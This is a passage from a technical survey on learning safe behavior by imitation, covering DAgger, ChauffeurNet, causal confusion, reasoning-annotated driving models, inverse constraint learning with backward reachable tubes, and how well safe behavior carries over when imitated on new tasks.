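The bound describes the worst case, and the extra cost is lower on a wide, empty road. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. Testing a policy on held-out recordings measures only ε, so it could not distinguish the two policies in the table, which have the same ε.

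### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the engineers record the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action he or she would have taken in each of those states.
4. The engineers add these pairs to the earlier data and train a new policy on all of it.
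5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can drive part of the time so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with states a better policy would never reach.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) tested DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the situations the learner's own driving leads to, on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

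In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration had started from that position. Policies trained with DAgger reached such positions during training, were shown what the expert would do there, and learned to get free.

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of T with a number *u*, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards:

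J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the error rate of the best available policy in the states the learners reached. If the expert can always undo a mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. For mistakes that can't be undone, which are often the most dangerous, *u* can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the original one.

DAgger recovers the expert's actions in states missing from the original data because the expert was skilled enough to avoid them, but it doesn't recover the reasons for those actions. An expert who answers "brake hard" for a car three meters from a pedestrian has not said how much distance would have been enough.

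Asking the expert is also dangerous on a real road, because step 2 puts a half-trained policy in control. The game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, but a street has no such reset. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a learner would get into. The expert could answer later from video, but the car would still have to get into those situations first.

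### Synthetic departures and collisions

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, avoided the danger by creating artificial examples of the states missing from the recorded driving. At the self-driving company Waymo, they had about 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to roughly 60 days of driving. Their model took a map-like view from above as input, with other road users drawn as boxes, and predicted the car's path. A model trained by imitation alone sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

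The team took recorded paths, moved the car by up to half a meter near the middle of each one, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original endpoint. They kept the altered paths that ran off the road or into other vehicles, since the recordings contained no real collisions. They also changed the objective:

total loss = w₁ × (distance from the expert's driving) + w₂ × (overlap with other road users, overlap with areas off the road, and similar penalties)

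The second part penalizes a collision directly, whatever the expert did, and L has no such term. For some training examples, the team set w₁ to zero so that the model did not learn to imitate the bad driving they had invented.

They then tested the models in simulation. In 20 trials that began with the car off-center and badly angled as it approached a curve, the model trained by imitation alone never recovered. Adding the altered paths to the training let it recover in half the trials, and the final model recovered in all of them. In another 20 trials with a parked car in the way, the imitation model collided about half the time and the final model in 10 percent. Some of the final model's collisions may have been unavoidable because the moving car started too fast to steer around the parked one.

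However, the imitation model predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final model did on 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving. Choosing between them by that measure would have meant picking the model that drove worse.

The collision penalty measures overlap with road users in the recording, so it does not cover hidden hazards that never appeared, such as a child who could have stepped out from behind a van. The model would still have to learn to slow beside vans by imitating drivers who did.

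*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator for a similar purpose, with a robot that learns a household task from a single video of a person doing it. The video shows the robot only what to do, so the designers had to specify several kinds of failure, such as collisions, excessive force and losing its grip. The robot learns to predict these failures in simulation before it tries the task, because learning this in the real world would be dangerous. It then tries movements close to the person's, choosing those with the lowest predicted risk, and backs up if none looks safe.

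Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, instead try to keep the robot in states where its training applies. They map the positions where the robot's camera can see the goal and the image resembles the demonstrations, and a second controller steers the robot back when it nears the edge of this area. On a real robot arm, this raised one policy's success rate from about 60 to about 86 percent. The method guarantees only that the policy does the task as well as it can, and a familiar position isn't necessarily a safe one. Ahmed and colleagues note that safety constraints often depend on context and are therefore harder to extract from demonstrations. For example, a spill is a serious danger in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory.

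### What a human takeover adds

Companies that test self-driving cars often put a person at the wheel who can take over. Suppose the car approaches the parked van at 30 miles an hour and the person brakes. The recording then contains an expert's action in a state that the policy reached, as in DAgger. It also contains an option the expert rejected, continuing at 30, which an ordinary demonstration would leave out.

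The takeover also marks when the person judged the risk too high, which is some evidence of how close is too close. The timing is approximate, because the person needs time to react and may wait longer if they trust the system. The absence of a takeover is weaker evidence, since the person may have been looking elsewhere.

The recording doesn't show why the person took over. They may have been thinking of a hidden child, the van's wing mirror, an oncoming car or a passenger's comfort, and each would call for a different rule at the next van. Nobody finds out whether harm would have followed without the takeover. But a takeover identifies a decision point, which interviewers otherwise have to find by going through the whole incident. Developers could use takeovers to choose which moments to ask the person about while they still remember them.

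Supervision of this kind is expensive, and Ahmed and colleagues consider it impractical for robots that are meant to work on their own. Khanal, A V and Rana (2026) also point out in *DISEIL* that if a person takes over only after the effects of a mistake have built up, the demonstration may teach the robot to recover from the mistake but not to avoid it.

Their method chooses which failures the expert should demonstrate and where each demonstration should begin:

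1. The robot practices in simulation, and the system collects the attempts that fail.
2. In each failed attempt, it looks for the first moment when the policy's error signal stays high for several steps.
3. It groups the failures by the position and angle of the object, the distance from the robot's hand to the object, and how far into the attempt the trouble began.
4. It picks one of the largest groups, favoring severe failures and kinds it has not recently corrected.
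5. Language models write a request for a demonstration, and a separate program checks that the robot can physically reach the proposed starting position.

With 20 added demonstrations, this method had the highest average success rate in all ten settings tested (five tasks, each with two kinds of input), tying in one. It beat the best rival by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Most of the experts were scripted programs, so the study provides little evidence of how people would cope with such requests. The method also needs failures to group, and developers can't let a car crash on a public road to collect them.

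### Hazards too rare to record

Some dangers are missing from the data simply because they are rare. If a hazard occurs at random once every *r* kilometers on average, the chance that it appears at least once in *d* kilometers of driving is:

1 − e^(−d/r)

If a hazard occurs once in 10 million kilometers, a dataset of 100,000 kilometers has about a 1 percent chance of including it. NVIDIA's driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) draws on a much larger dataset, with 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities. Assuming an average speed of 50 kilometers an hour, that is 4 million kilometers, which would have a 33 percent chance of including the hazard. A 95 percent chance would take about 30 million kilometers, and even then the data might contain only a few examples.

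Each such hazard is rare, but there are many kinds. If there were 1,000 kinds and a car met each one once in 10 million kilometers, it would meet one of them about every 10,000 kilometers. A dataset of 100,000 kilometers would contain about ten of the kinds, and one of 4 million kilometers would contain about 330. A car trained on the smaller dataset would meet a kind of hazard absent from its data about every 10,000 kilometers. Forty times as much data would lengthen that interval only to about 15,000 kilometers.

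A model's average error is a poor indicator of hazards missing from its training data. One *Alpamayo-R1* experiment increased the training data from 500,000 to 2 million video segments while keeping computation fixed. The average error in the predicted path fell only from 0.880 to 0.874 meters. Longer training might have reduced the error further, but a hazard absent from both the training and test data would not affect either figure.

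A policy may handle a new hazard because it resembles a familiar one, just as a driver who has never seen a sofa fall off a truck will still brake for it. Whether the policy does so depends on what it learned from ordinary cases, including whether it correctly learned what caused the expert to brake.

### Copying the wrong cause

A policy can fail because it mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause, which de Haan and colleagues call causal misidentification. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well, because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. But when the policy drives, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off. The same network trained with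 the dashboard hidden learns to attend to the pedestrian.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake in terms of two probabilities:

P(brake | light on) is close to 1

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake), which is much lower

The "do" means that someone switches the light on and changes nothing else. A human driver would not brake just because the light came on. The recordings never show this case, since the light and the braking always occur together.

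Bansal and colleagues describe a similar risk with stop signs. A model that receives the car's recent movement as input may learn to stop at a sign only if the car is already slowing down. This rule fits the recordings because the human driver always begins to slow before stopping. When the model drives, nothing starts the slowing, so the car never stops. The team therefore hid the car's past movement in half of the training examples.

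A driving experiment in a video game, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, compared a policy that was given the car's past positions with one that was not. The policy with past positions predicted held-out human driving better, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

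*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as the hidden common cause of the braking and the brake light. A camera can record a pedestrian in plain view, but when a driver brakes because a child might be behind a van, it can record only the van. The policy then has to rely on something that correlates with the driver's thought, such as the van's shape, the narrow gap or the car already slowing.

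To find the right cause, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act as many policies, each ignoring a different set of inputs. Ten inputs give 1,024 possible sets. The researchers then either ask an expert about the states in which these policies disagree most, or let the policies act and see which does best. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, but both options again involve letting unproven policies act. The method also can't show why the van matters, because a driver who fears a hidden child and one who fears scraping the van are both responding to the van.

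Teachers can also point out what mattered. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues let people attach markers to relevant objects and describe in words what they are attending to while teaching a robot arm. If a bowl always stands beside the coffee cup during the lessons, a robot trained by ordinary imitation may learn to reach for the spot next to the bowl. A marker on the cup prevents this. In a user study, the extra information reduced the total teaching time and improved the robot's performance in new situations. But a marker shows only which object mattered, so a teacher who marked a parked van would still need words to mention the child hidden behind it.

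### Driving models trained on written reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* adds reasons on a large scale. The model looks at the road, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then predicts a path for the next six seconds. Its training data include 700,000 video segments with written reasons. If *r* is the written reason, the objective becomes:

L = −(1/M) Σ log π(r, a | s) = −(1/M) Σ [log π(r | s) + log π(a | s, r)]

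The model therefore learns to imitate explanations as well as actions. The formula lets the explanation influence the action but doesn't force the two to agree.

People who watched the clips wrote some of the reasons for the drivers' decisions, and models such as GPT-5 wrote most of them. The drivers wrote none. NVIDIA says about 10 percent of the data needs to be human-verified. An annotator first watches the two seconds before a decision and lists whatever could have influenced it. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes a reason using the causes already listed. This order prevents one kind of hindsight, in which an annotator attributes braking to a pedestrian who had not yet appeared.

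But the reasons are still an observer's guess at what plausibly caused the behavior. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain even their own actions this way. If a driver slowed to read a house number, an annotator who sees a parked van may well write that the driver slowed for the van. NVIDIA found that GPT-5 and human evaluators agreed 92 percent of the time when they judged the machine-written reasons, but both could be convinced by a reason the driver never had in mind.

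The labeling rules also exclude some of what experienced drivers know. Annotators work on clips that contain a clear driving decision, and write "None" where the decision doesn't change. If a driver sees a ball beside the van, gets ready to brake and carries on at 20, the annotators would have nothing to explain. NVIDIA criticizes earlier datasets for vague advice to be cautious and for hypothetical factors with no direct link to what the car did. Leaving these out makes the labels more precise, but an experienced driver's thoughts about a hidden child are largely hypothetical. The rules do cover some anticipation, such as a pedestrian who seems about to cross, but neither the list of scenarios nor the list of decisions has an entry for slowing beside something that could hide a person.

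Even with these gaps, the reasons improved the model's predictions. The team trained three versions on the same clips and measured how far the best of six predicted paths lay from the human driver's path. On difficult scenes, the results were:

| What the model learned to produce | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|
| Path only | 0.994 m |
| Basic maneuvers, such as "gentle decelerate", and path | 0.928 m |
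| Written reasons and path | 0.868 m |

The written reasons reduced the error by about 12 percent compared with the path alone. Roughly half of that improvement came from naming the maneuvers, without giving reasons. On more ordinary scenes, the reduction was about 5 percent.

The evidence on safety is weaker. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 percent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, a difference of about one scene, with margins of error of 3 and 2 points. The other road users also followed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

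A further experiment tested whether better explanations lead to better driving. After the initial training, the team rewarded the model for explanations that another AI model judged to be close to the labeled ones:

| Reward added after the initial training | Explanation score (0 to 5) | Agreement between explanation and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
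| Explanation and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Explanation, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for its explanations made them much better, but the car's path became less likely to match them and moved slightly further from the human driver's. A developer who read only the explanations would have overestimated the model's improvement. Rewarding agreement between the explanations and the path corrected the mismatch, but close encounters fell most when the team penalized unsafe paths directly, as Bansal and colleagues had done seven years earlier.

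## Inferring a forbidden region from safe trajectories

Engineers can penalize a driving system for unsafe behavior only if they can define what is unsafe. A collision is easy to define as an overlap between two vehicles, but *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives tailgating as an example of a danger that is hard to specify formally. Experts can still demonstrate how to do a task while avoiding such a danger. Inverse constraint learning uses these demonstrations to infer the safety constraint the expert was following.

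Inverse constraint learning needs a known goal, which engineers write as a reward, a number that rises as the task goes better. They then look for behavior that would have earned more reward than what the expert chose. Suppose a driver wants to arrive soon and could pass parked vans at 30 miles an hour, but always passes them at 20. Something other than the goal must have ruled out the faster pass. The imitation objective L does not use the goal, so it treats the faster pass like any other action missing from the recording. Inverse constraint learning can identify it as an option the driver probably rejected.

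### Shortcuts the expert declined

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) present an early version in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that the expert takes the most efficient safe route, or close to it, so any more efficient route must be unsafe somewhere. Their program generates more efficient routes and searches for a region that touches every one of them and none of the demonstrations.

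They illustrate this on a five-by-five grid with a hidden U-shaped obstacle. Each of the 25 squares could be safe or unsafe, which allows about 34 million possible unsafe regions. The table gives the number still possible after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Using the demonstrations alone | Also using the cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
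| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not distinguish between the last three candidates. They differ only in which of two squares they include, and no task on the grid has a more efficient route that passes through just one of those squares.

A route that does better on the expert's objective than the demonstrated one must contain at least one unsafe state, but the learner can't tell which. Chou and colleagues narrow this down by keeping most of a demonstrated route fixed and changing a small part of it. They also prove that a learner can be certain only about the outer layer of an unsafe region, no thicker than the distance covered in one step. Any route to the middle has to cross that layer, so the layer alone explains why the expert stayed away.

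Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for experts who don't always take the best route. In their model, the probability of a route depends on its total reward R:

P(route) = e^R(route) / Z

The model gives each permitted route a probability of e^R/Z, where R is the route's reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. Suppose people can cross a room in five steps over a patch of floor or in seven steps around it, and each step lowers the reward by one. If the patch is open, the model gives the longer route a probability of about 12 percent, and the chance that ten people in a row would take it is about 6 in 10 billion. If a constraint closes the patch, the longer route has a probability of 1. The method adds the constraint that rules out the routes with the most total probability without ruling out any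 demonstrated route, and repeats this until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

The method has to stop adding to the constraint at some point, because the demonstrations become most probable if the constraint forbids everything the experts did not do. Scobee and Sastry first learned the reward from people crossing an empty floor, then tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the same floor. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free squares as forbidden.

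### Training a learner and comparing it with the expert

Listing routes becomes impractical for a robot with many joints. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use a learner that practices in simulation instead:

1. The learner trains to earn as much reward as it can, with little or no constraint at first.
2. The engineers compare the states it visits with the states in the demonstrations.
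3. They train a constraint function *c* to give high values to states the learner visits and low values to states the expert visits.
4. The learner trains again, this time to maximize its reward minus λ × *c*. The weight λ rises while the learner is breaking the constraint.
5. The engineers repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

A learner might at first drive past the van at 40 miles an hour. The expert never does this, so *c* rises for that state and the learner slows down in the next round. This repeats until the learner's driving resembles the expert's. Because the learner acts for itself throughout, it also encounters the results of its own errors, which accumulate under ordinary imitation.

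Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of the constraints found in this way will produce a learner that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. The proof assumes that *c* can represent the true constraint. The guarantee covers the learner's behavior on the demonstrated task, but the constraint itself could still be wrong. If two constraints differ only at states the expert never visits, the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either one.

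A constraint learned from a single task often forbids far too much. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where each of ten tasks had its own start and goal. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. A single constraint trained on the data from all ten tasks recovered most of the real walls, and the learner never had to touch them.

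### The point at which harm becomes unavoidable

A constraint learned in this way usually covers more than the harm itself. Consider a car heading for a wall at 20 meters per second, or about 45 miles an hour. If its brakes can slow it by 8 meters per second squared, and we ignore the driver's reaction time, the distance it needs to stop is:

v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here those in which the car has hit the wall. A car moving at 20 meters per second, 24 meters from the wall, has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and all states from which the harm is unavoidable.

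Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the failure set from the tube. Their lemma states that the best ways of doing the task without ever entering the failure set are exactly the same as the best ways of doing it without ever entering the tube. An expert who entered the tube would eventually enter the failure set, so anyone who always avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube. The tube includes the failure set, so anyone who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set. A driver who thinks "don't hit the wall" and one who thinks "never get within 25 meters at this speed" would leave identical recordings.

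They then work out what the learning loop finds after one round. Let ρ(s) be how often someone visits state *s*. The best possible constraint function for telling the learner's states from the expert's is:

c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s))

*c* is zero for a state that the learner and the expert visit equally often, about 4.6 for one that the learner visits 100 times as often, and infinite for one that only the learner visits. Qadri and colleagues add some randomness to the learner's behavior so that it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert never enters the tube, so *c* is infinite everywhere inside it.

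The learned region matches the tube exactly only if *c* is also finite everywhere outside it, which requires the expert to visit every safe state. The theorem guarantees this by assuming that the expert behaves partly at random too. In the wall example, the expert would sometimes have to be 26 meters from the wall at 20 meters per second and then brake as hard as possible, which few careful drivers do. A driver who never brakes harder than 4 meters per second squared would never be within 50 meters of the wall at that speed, so 50 meters would look like the limit. The assumption therefore fails for the experts whose caution is most worth copying. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee and suggest pooling demonstrations from many tasks, which helps only if some tasks bring experts close to the limit.

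(Scobee and Sastry had already built a related step into their method. If an action is certain to lead to a state with no permitted way out, they forbid the action too, and they repeat this until there is nothing left to add.)

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them off course. The agile car could reverse fast enough to overcome the disturbance, and the sluggish one could barely reverse. For each car, they trained expert policies that were given the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They ran the learning loop on these demonstrations and separately computed the true tube from the cars' equations of motion.

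The learned region resembled the true tube for both cars, and the sluggish car's region was clearly larger, even though both cars avoided the same obstacle. The agile car's tube was hardly bigger than the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile systems, and Qadri and colleagues think this gave the impression that the method recovers the failure set. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations seldom covered. The test used one obstacle and simulated experts, so it supports the theory but doesn't show how well the method would work on recordings of people.

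The theory applies less clearly to the parked van. Qadri and colleagues count a state as inside the tube if the worst possible disturbance would make the harm unavoidable, and a child stepping out could be such a disturbance. A car doing 20 miles an hour can just stop for a child who appears 15 meters ahead, but a car doing 30 cannot. If the child could also appear 5 meters ahead, the car doing 20 would be inside the tube as well. Careful drivers accept that small risk, so their chosen speed doesn't mark the edge of the tube. Their behavior may be closer to the soft constraints in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022), which have to hold only on average over many trips.

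### Taking the constraint onto ice

The tube depends on the vehicle and the road, so a constraint learned in one setting can be wrong in another. If the road to the wall is icy and the brakes can slow the car at only 2 meters per second squared, the car now needs 100 meters to stop from 20 meters per second.

If the engineers learned the constraint on a dry road, it permits 20 meters per second until the car is 25 meters from the wall. A system that only checks whether its current state is permitted would keep that speed until then, brake, and hit the wall at about 17 meters per second.

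A planner that looks ahead using the road's actual friction would stay safe with the same constraint. It would predict that a car still traveling at 20 meters per second 90 meters from the wall must later enter the forbidden region, however hard it brakes, so it would start braking at 100 meters, as it would with the correct constraint for ice.

The wall example conflicts with Qadri and colleagues' prediction that a constraint learned from a moderately agile vehicle will make a sluggish one overcautious. If a car on ice enters the region learned on the dry road, it will hit the wall anyway, so forbidding that region rules out nothing safe. The same argument applies whenever the more agile vehicle's tube lies inside the less agile vehicle's, as they assume it does.

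Moving a constraint in the other direction does cause needless caution. A constraint learned on ice would limit a car on a dry road to about 14 meters per second at 50 meters from the wall, where 28 would be safe. Looking ahead does not help, because the constraint forbids states from which the car could easily stop.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under several dynamics and keeping only the region that all of them forbid, which should come closer to the failure set. In the wall example, the region forbidden on both roads is the one from the dry road, which still begins 25 meters from the wall at 20 meters per second. To shrink it to the wall, the engineers would need demonstrations from a vehicle that can stop almost instantly.

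### Dangerous states and useless ones

Experts also avoid places that are safe but useless to them. Suppose an unsafe bridge would shorten an expert driver's trip and a dead-end street would lengthen it. The expert uses neither in 200 trips. An unconstrained learner that acts partly at random crosses the bridge on 75 percent of its trips and enters the dead end on 1 percent.

The formula for *c* gives infinity for both the bridge and the dead end, but the evidence that the bridge is forbidden is much stronger. If the expert had been as willing as the learner to cross the bridge, the chance of no crossings in 200 trips would be practically zero. The same chance for the dead end is about 13 percent, so its absence from the recordings means little. With unlimited demonstrations, the difference would be obvious because the theorem's partly random expert would occasionally enter the dead end but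 never cross the bridge. With only 200, a learner can easily treat the dead end as forbidden.

Yang and Sibai found an error of this kind when they built on Qadri and colleagues' result. In one of their simulations, 150 demonstrations took a robot close to a central obstacle. The learned constraint marked the obstacle correctly but also marked outlying areas that the expert had no reason to visit. They then used learned constraints to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trained a safety filter on those labels to override dangerous commands. A simulated drone that had to avoid the ground still collided in 17 percent of runs with this filter, or 9 percent with a slower form of training. With a filter trained on the correct labels, it collided in 1.5 percent. Errors in the learned constraint can therefore cause crashes as well as needless caution.

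The opposite mistake is to overlook a constraint that the expert had no reason to break. In one of Scobee and Sastry's grid tests, a rule forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, and the goal lay to the right. The method did not detect the rule, because hardly anyone would have made that move even if it had been allowed. Missing the rule does little harm while the task stays the same, but if a new goal lay up and to the left, the learner would have no reason to avoid the forbidden move.

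Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, reduce the confusion between useless and dangerous states by concentrating on alternatives that pay better:

1. They use the safe demonstrations to train a model of how the robot moves.
2. They take a short stretch of a demonstration and randomly change the expert's actions.
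3. They use the model to predict where the changed actions would lead and how much reward would follow, including an estimate for the rest of the task.
4. They keep the versions that would earn more than the expert's actions, and train the constraint to forbid them.

If the expert behaved optimally and the predictions are exact, every alternative route the method keeps must break the constraint at some point. A pointless detour earns less than the expert's route, so the method does not label it as forbidden.

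In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the new method's inferred region and the true one averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.43, even though its training data also included behavior that may have broken the constraint. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method had 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than ICSDICE. One walking robot still broke the constraint on 2.8 of every 1,000 steps, down from 87.5 with ICSDICE, so a robot that must never break it would need other protection. The predictions are also least reliable away from the demonstrations, where they are most needed.

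*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) estimates how safe individual states are rather than trying to recover the constraint. It trains a policy to act safely, including in states that the demonstrations never reached.

### When the goal is also unknown

All methods that infer a constraint from rewards the expert passed up depend on knowing the expert's goal. Gaurav and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a person is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both, so they assume the reward is known. Chou and colleagues also assume a known reward.

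Suppose a delivery driver always takes an eight-minute main road instead of a five-minute lane past a school. The driver may have a strict rule against using the lane, or may dislike it as much as an extra ten minutes of driving. Any dislike worth more than three minutes explains the choice. These explanations predict different choices only when circumstances change. If roadworks lengthen the main road to 20 minutes, a driver with a ten-minute dislike will switch to the lane, while one with a strict rule will stay on the main road.

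Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form of this result. Under certain technical conditions, the best behavior for a reward R subject to a safety constraint is identical to the best behavior with no constraint and the reward:

R − ξ × (safety cost)

Here ξ is a penalty on unsafe behavior, set just high enough to keep the expert within the constraint, so an observer could explain all of the expert's behavior as a preference. But the right penalty varies, as the roadworks show, so this explanation may fail in other situations. They prove that a learned reward works under new dynamics and new safety constraints only if it equals the expert's true reward up to an added constant. Their analysis also assumes that the learner knows the safety constraints. The problem is harder if the learner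 knows neither the constraints nor the reward.

Recovering a constraint exactly requires demanding conditions, even when the reward is known. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show that a learner can recover straight-line constraints if it knows how many there are and when each one limited the expert. On a flat floor, two points where the expert's path touches a straight boundary are enough to draw it, but someone has to identify those points. For a more general case, Kim and colleagues would need as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. A five-by-five grid with eight moves per square could require 200 policies, each optimal and each limited by the constraint. They consider exact recovery too ambitious and show that, without it, a learner given enough varied tasks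 can be about as safe as the expert on average over similar tasks.

A method can avoid assuming a reward by treating everything outside the demonstrated behavior as unsafe. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, by David Lindner and others, in which the learner may only combine behavior that experts have already shown. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner may do very badly on a new task.

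Scobee and Sastry's test with the volunteers suggests another way, recording people doing the same task with the danger removed. That is possible when the danger is an obstacle on the floor, but engineers can't easily record how a driver would pass parked vans if no child could step out.

### What an explanation would add

These studies do not compare learned constraints with explanations, but we can infer from the wall example how the two would differ. "Do not hit the wall" names the failure set, which safe demonstrations cannot separate from the tube. The instruction is equally correct on a dry road, on ice and for a loaded truck. If someone knocks the wall down, the instruction no longer restricts the car, but a learned constraint would still keep it away from the empty space.

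However, the instruction gives no stopping distance. A system that interpreted it correctly but overestimated its braking power could still hit the wall. To turn the instruction into a limit of 25 or 100 meters, the system needs data on its speed, braking power and the road surface, or it needs to learn their effects by practicing in simulation. Demonstrations on a dry road can supply a limit for that road without this information, though that limit will be too strict if the drivers always braked early.

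An expert could also state a distance, such as "on ice, start braking four times as far away", but experts don't always give a number. The surgeons' checklist for colonoscopy, for example, set no limit on how hard to push. Recordings of how hard careful surgeons push would at least show a range that is normally safe. The surgeons' explanation would add that they stay within this range to avoid injuring the bowel, which a learner would need to know when a patient's bowel is unusually fragile and the normal range no longer applies.

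## Imitating a safe teacher on unfamiliar tasks

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems trained by imitation carry safe behavior over to new tasks, as a driver who has learned to slow beside parked vans usually does on a new street. They trained some students to copy a safe teacher and others to copy a teacher that did the same tasks while ignoring safety. Both kinds of student did about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new ones the safe teacher was much harder to copy.

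Slutzky and colleagues divide safety into avoiding risk and handling it. A system avoids risk by staying out of states known to be forbidden, such as restricted airspace. It handles risk by performing well despite problems it could not prevent, such as a gust of wind or a phishing message. For example, a driver avoids risk by keeping out of the oncoming lane and handles it by braking for a child who has run into the road.

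### Filling in customer records

In the most realistic experiment, an AI agent used a web browser to fill in forms in customer-records software. Each task was a template, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state, and the researchers ran it nine times with different details. Both teachers were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but only the safe one received seven written rules. Under these rules, it had to warn the user:

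- before saving personal information or a deal worth more than $5,000
- before filling in a new contact that had neither a phone number nor an email address
- immediately before entering anything suspicious, such as a phone number without ten digits or a due date earlier than the start date (five of the seven rules were of this kind).

The student was a Llama model with about a billion parameters. It trained on one teacher's actions in 24 tasks and never had access to the rules. If an instruction contained a seven-digit phone number, the safe teacher would warn the user, type the number, finish the form, warn the user again about the personal information, and save. From this, the student could learn to warn about short numbers, about all phone numbers, or whenever it reaches that point in that form.

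The researchers kept six other tasks for testing. The error is the share of actions in which the student did not exactly match its teacher:

| Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |
| Unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |

Moving to new tasks added about one point to the error of students imitating the unsafe teacher and more than nine points for those imitating the safe one. The first column comes from runs held out of training, so the students could not simply have memorized the answers.

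Warnings count as actions, and a student's actions must match the teacher's exactly, so a student that gave the right warning in different words would score no better than one that gave no warning. Over the same 270 runs, the safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe one 2,349, so about 12 percent of the safe teacher's actions were extra, presumably mostly warnings. If a student matched none of these extra actions and had the unsafe student's error rate on the rest, its total error would be about 27 percent. Unmatched warnings could explain the whole gap, but the error rate doesn't show how many were missing and how many were only worded differently.

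### Flying to a new target

A second experiment used a simulated quadcopter that had two seconds to fly to a target. One safe teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes, which stayed in the same places throughout. Another had trained against an adversary that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The students saw only the quadcopter's current state and the target, and trained on 30 targets before the researchers tested them on 10 others:

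| Teacher | Error on training targets | Error on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |

This error is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's rotor commands, divided by the squared size of the teacher's command and multiplied by 10,000. Squaring makes the gap look larger. Taking the square root shows that, on new targets, the student's commands typically differ from the teacher's by about 5 percent for the teacher that ignores safety, 12 percent for the one that avoids cubes and 14 percent for the one that handles disturbances. On training targets, the difference is below 1 percent for all three.

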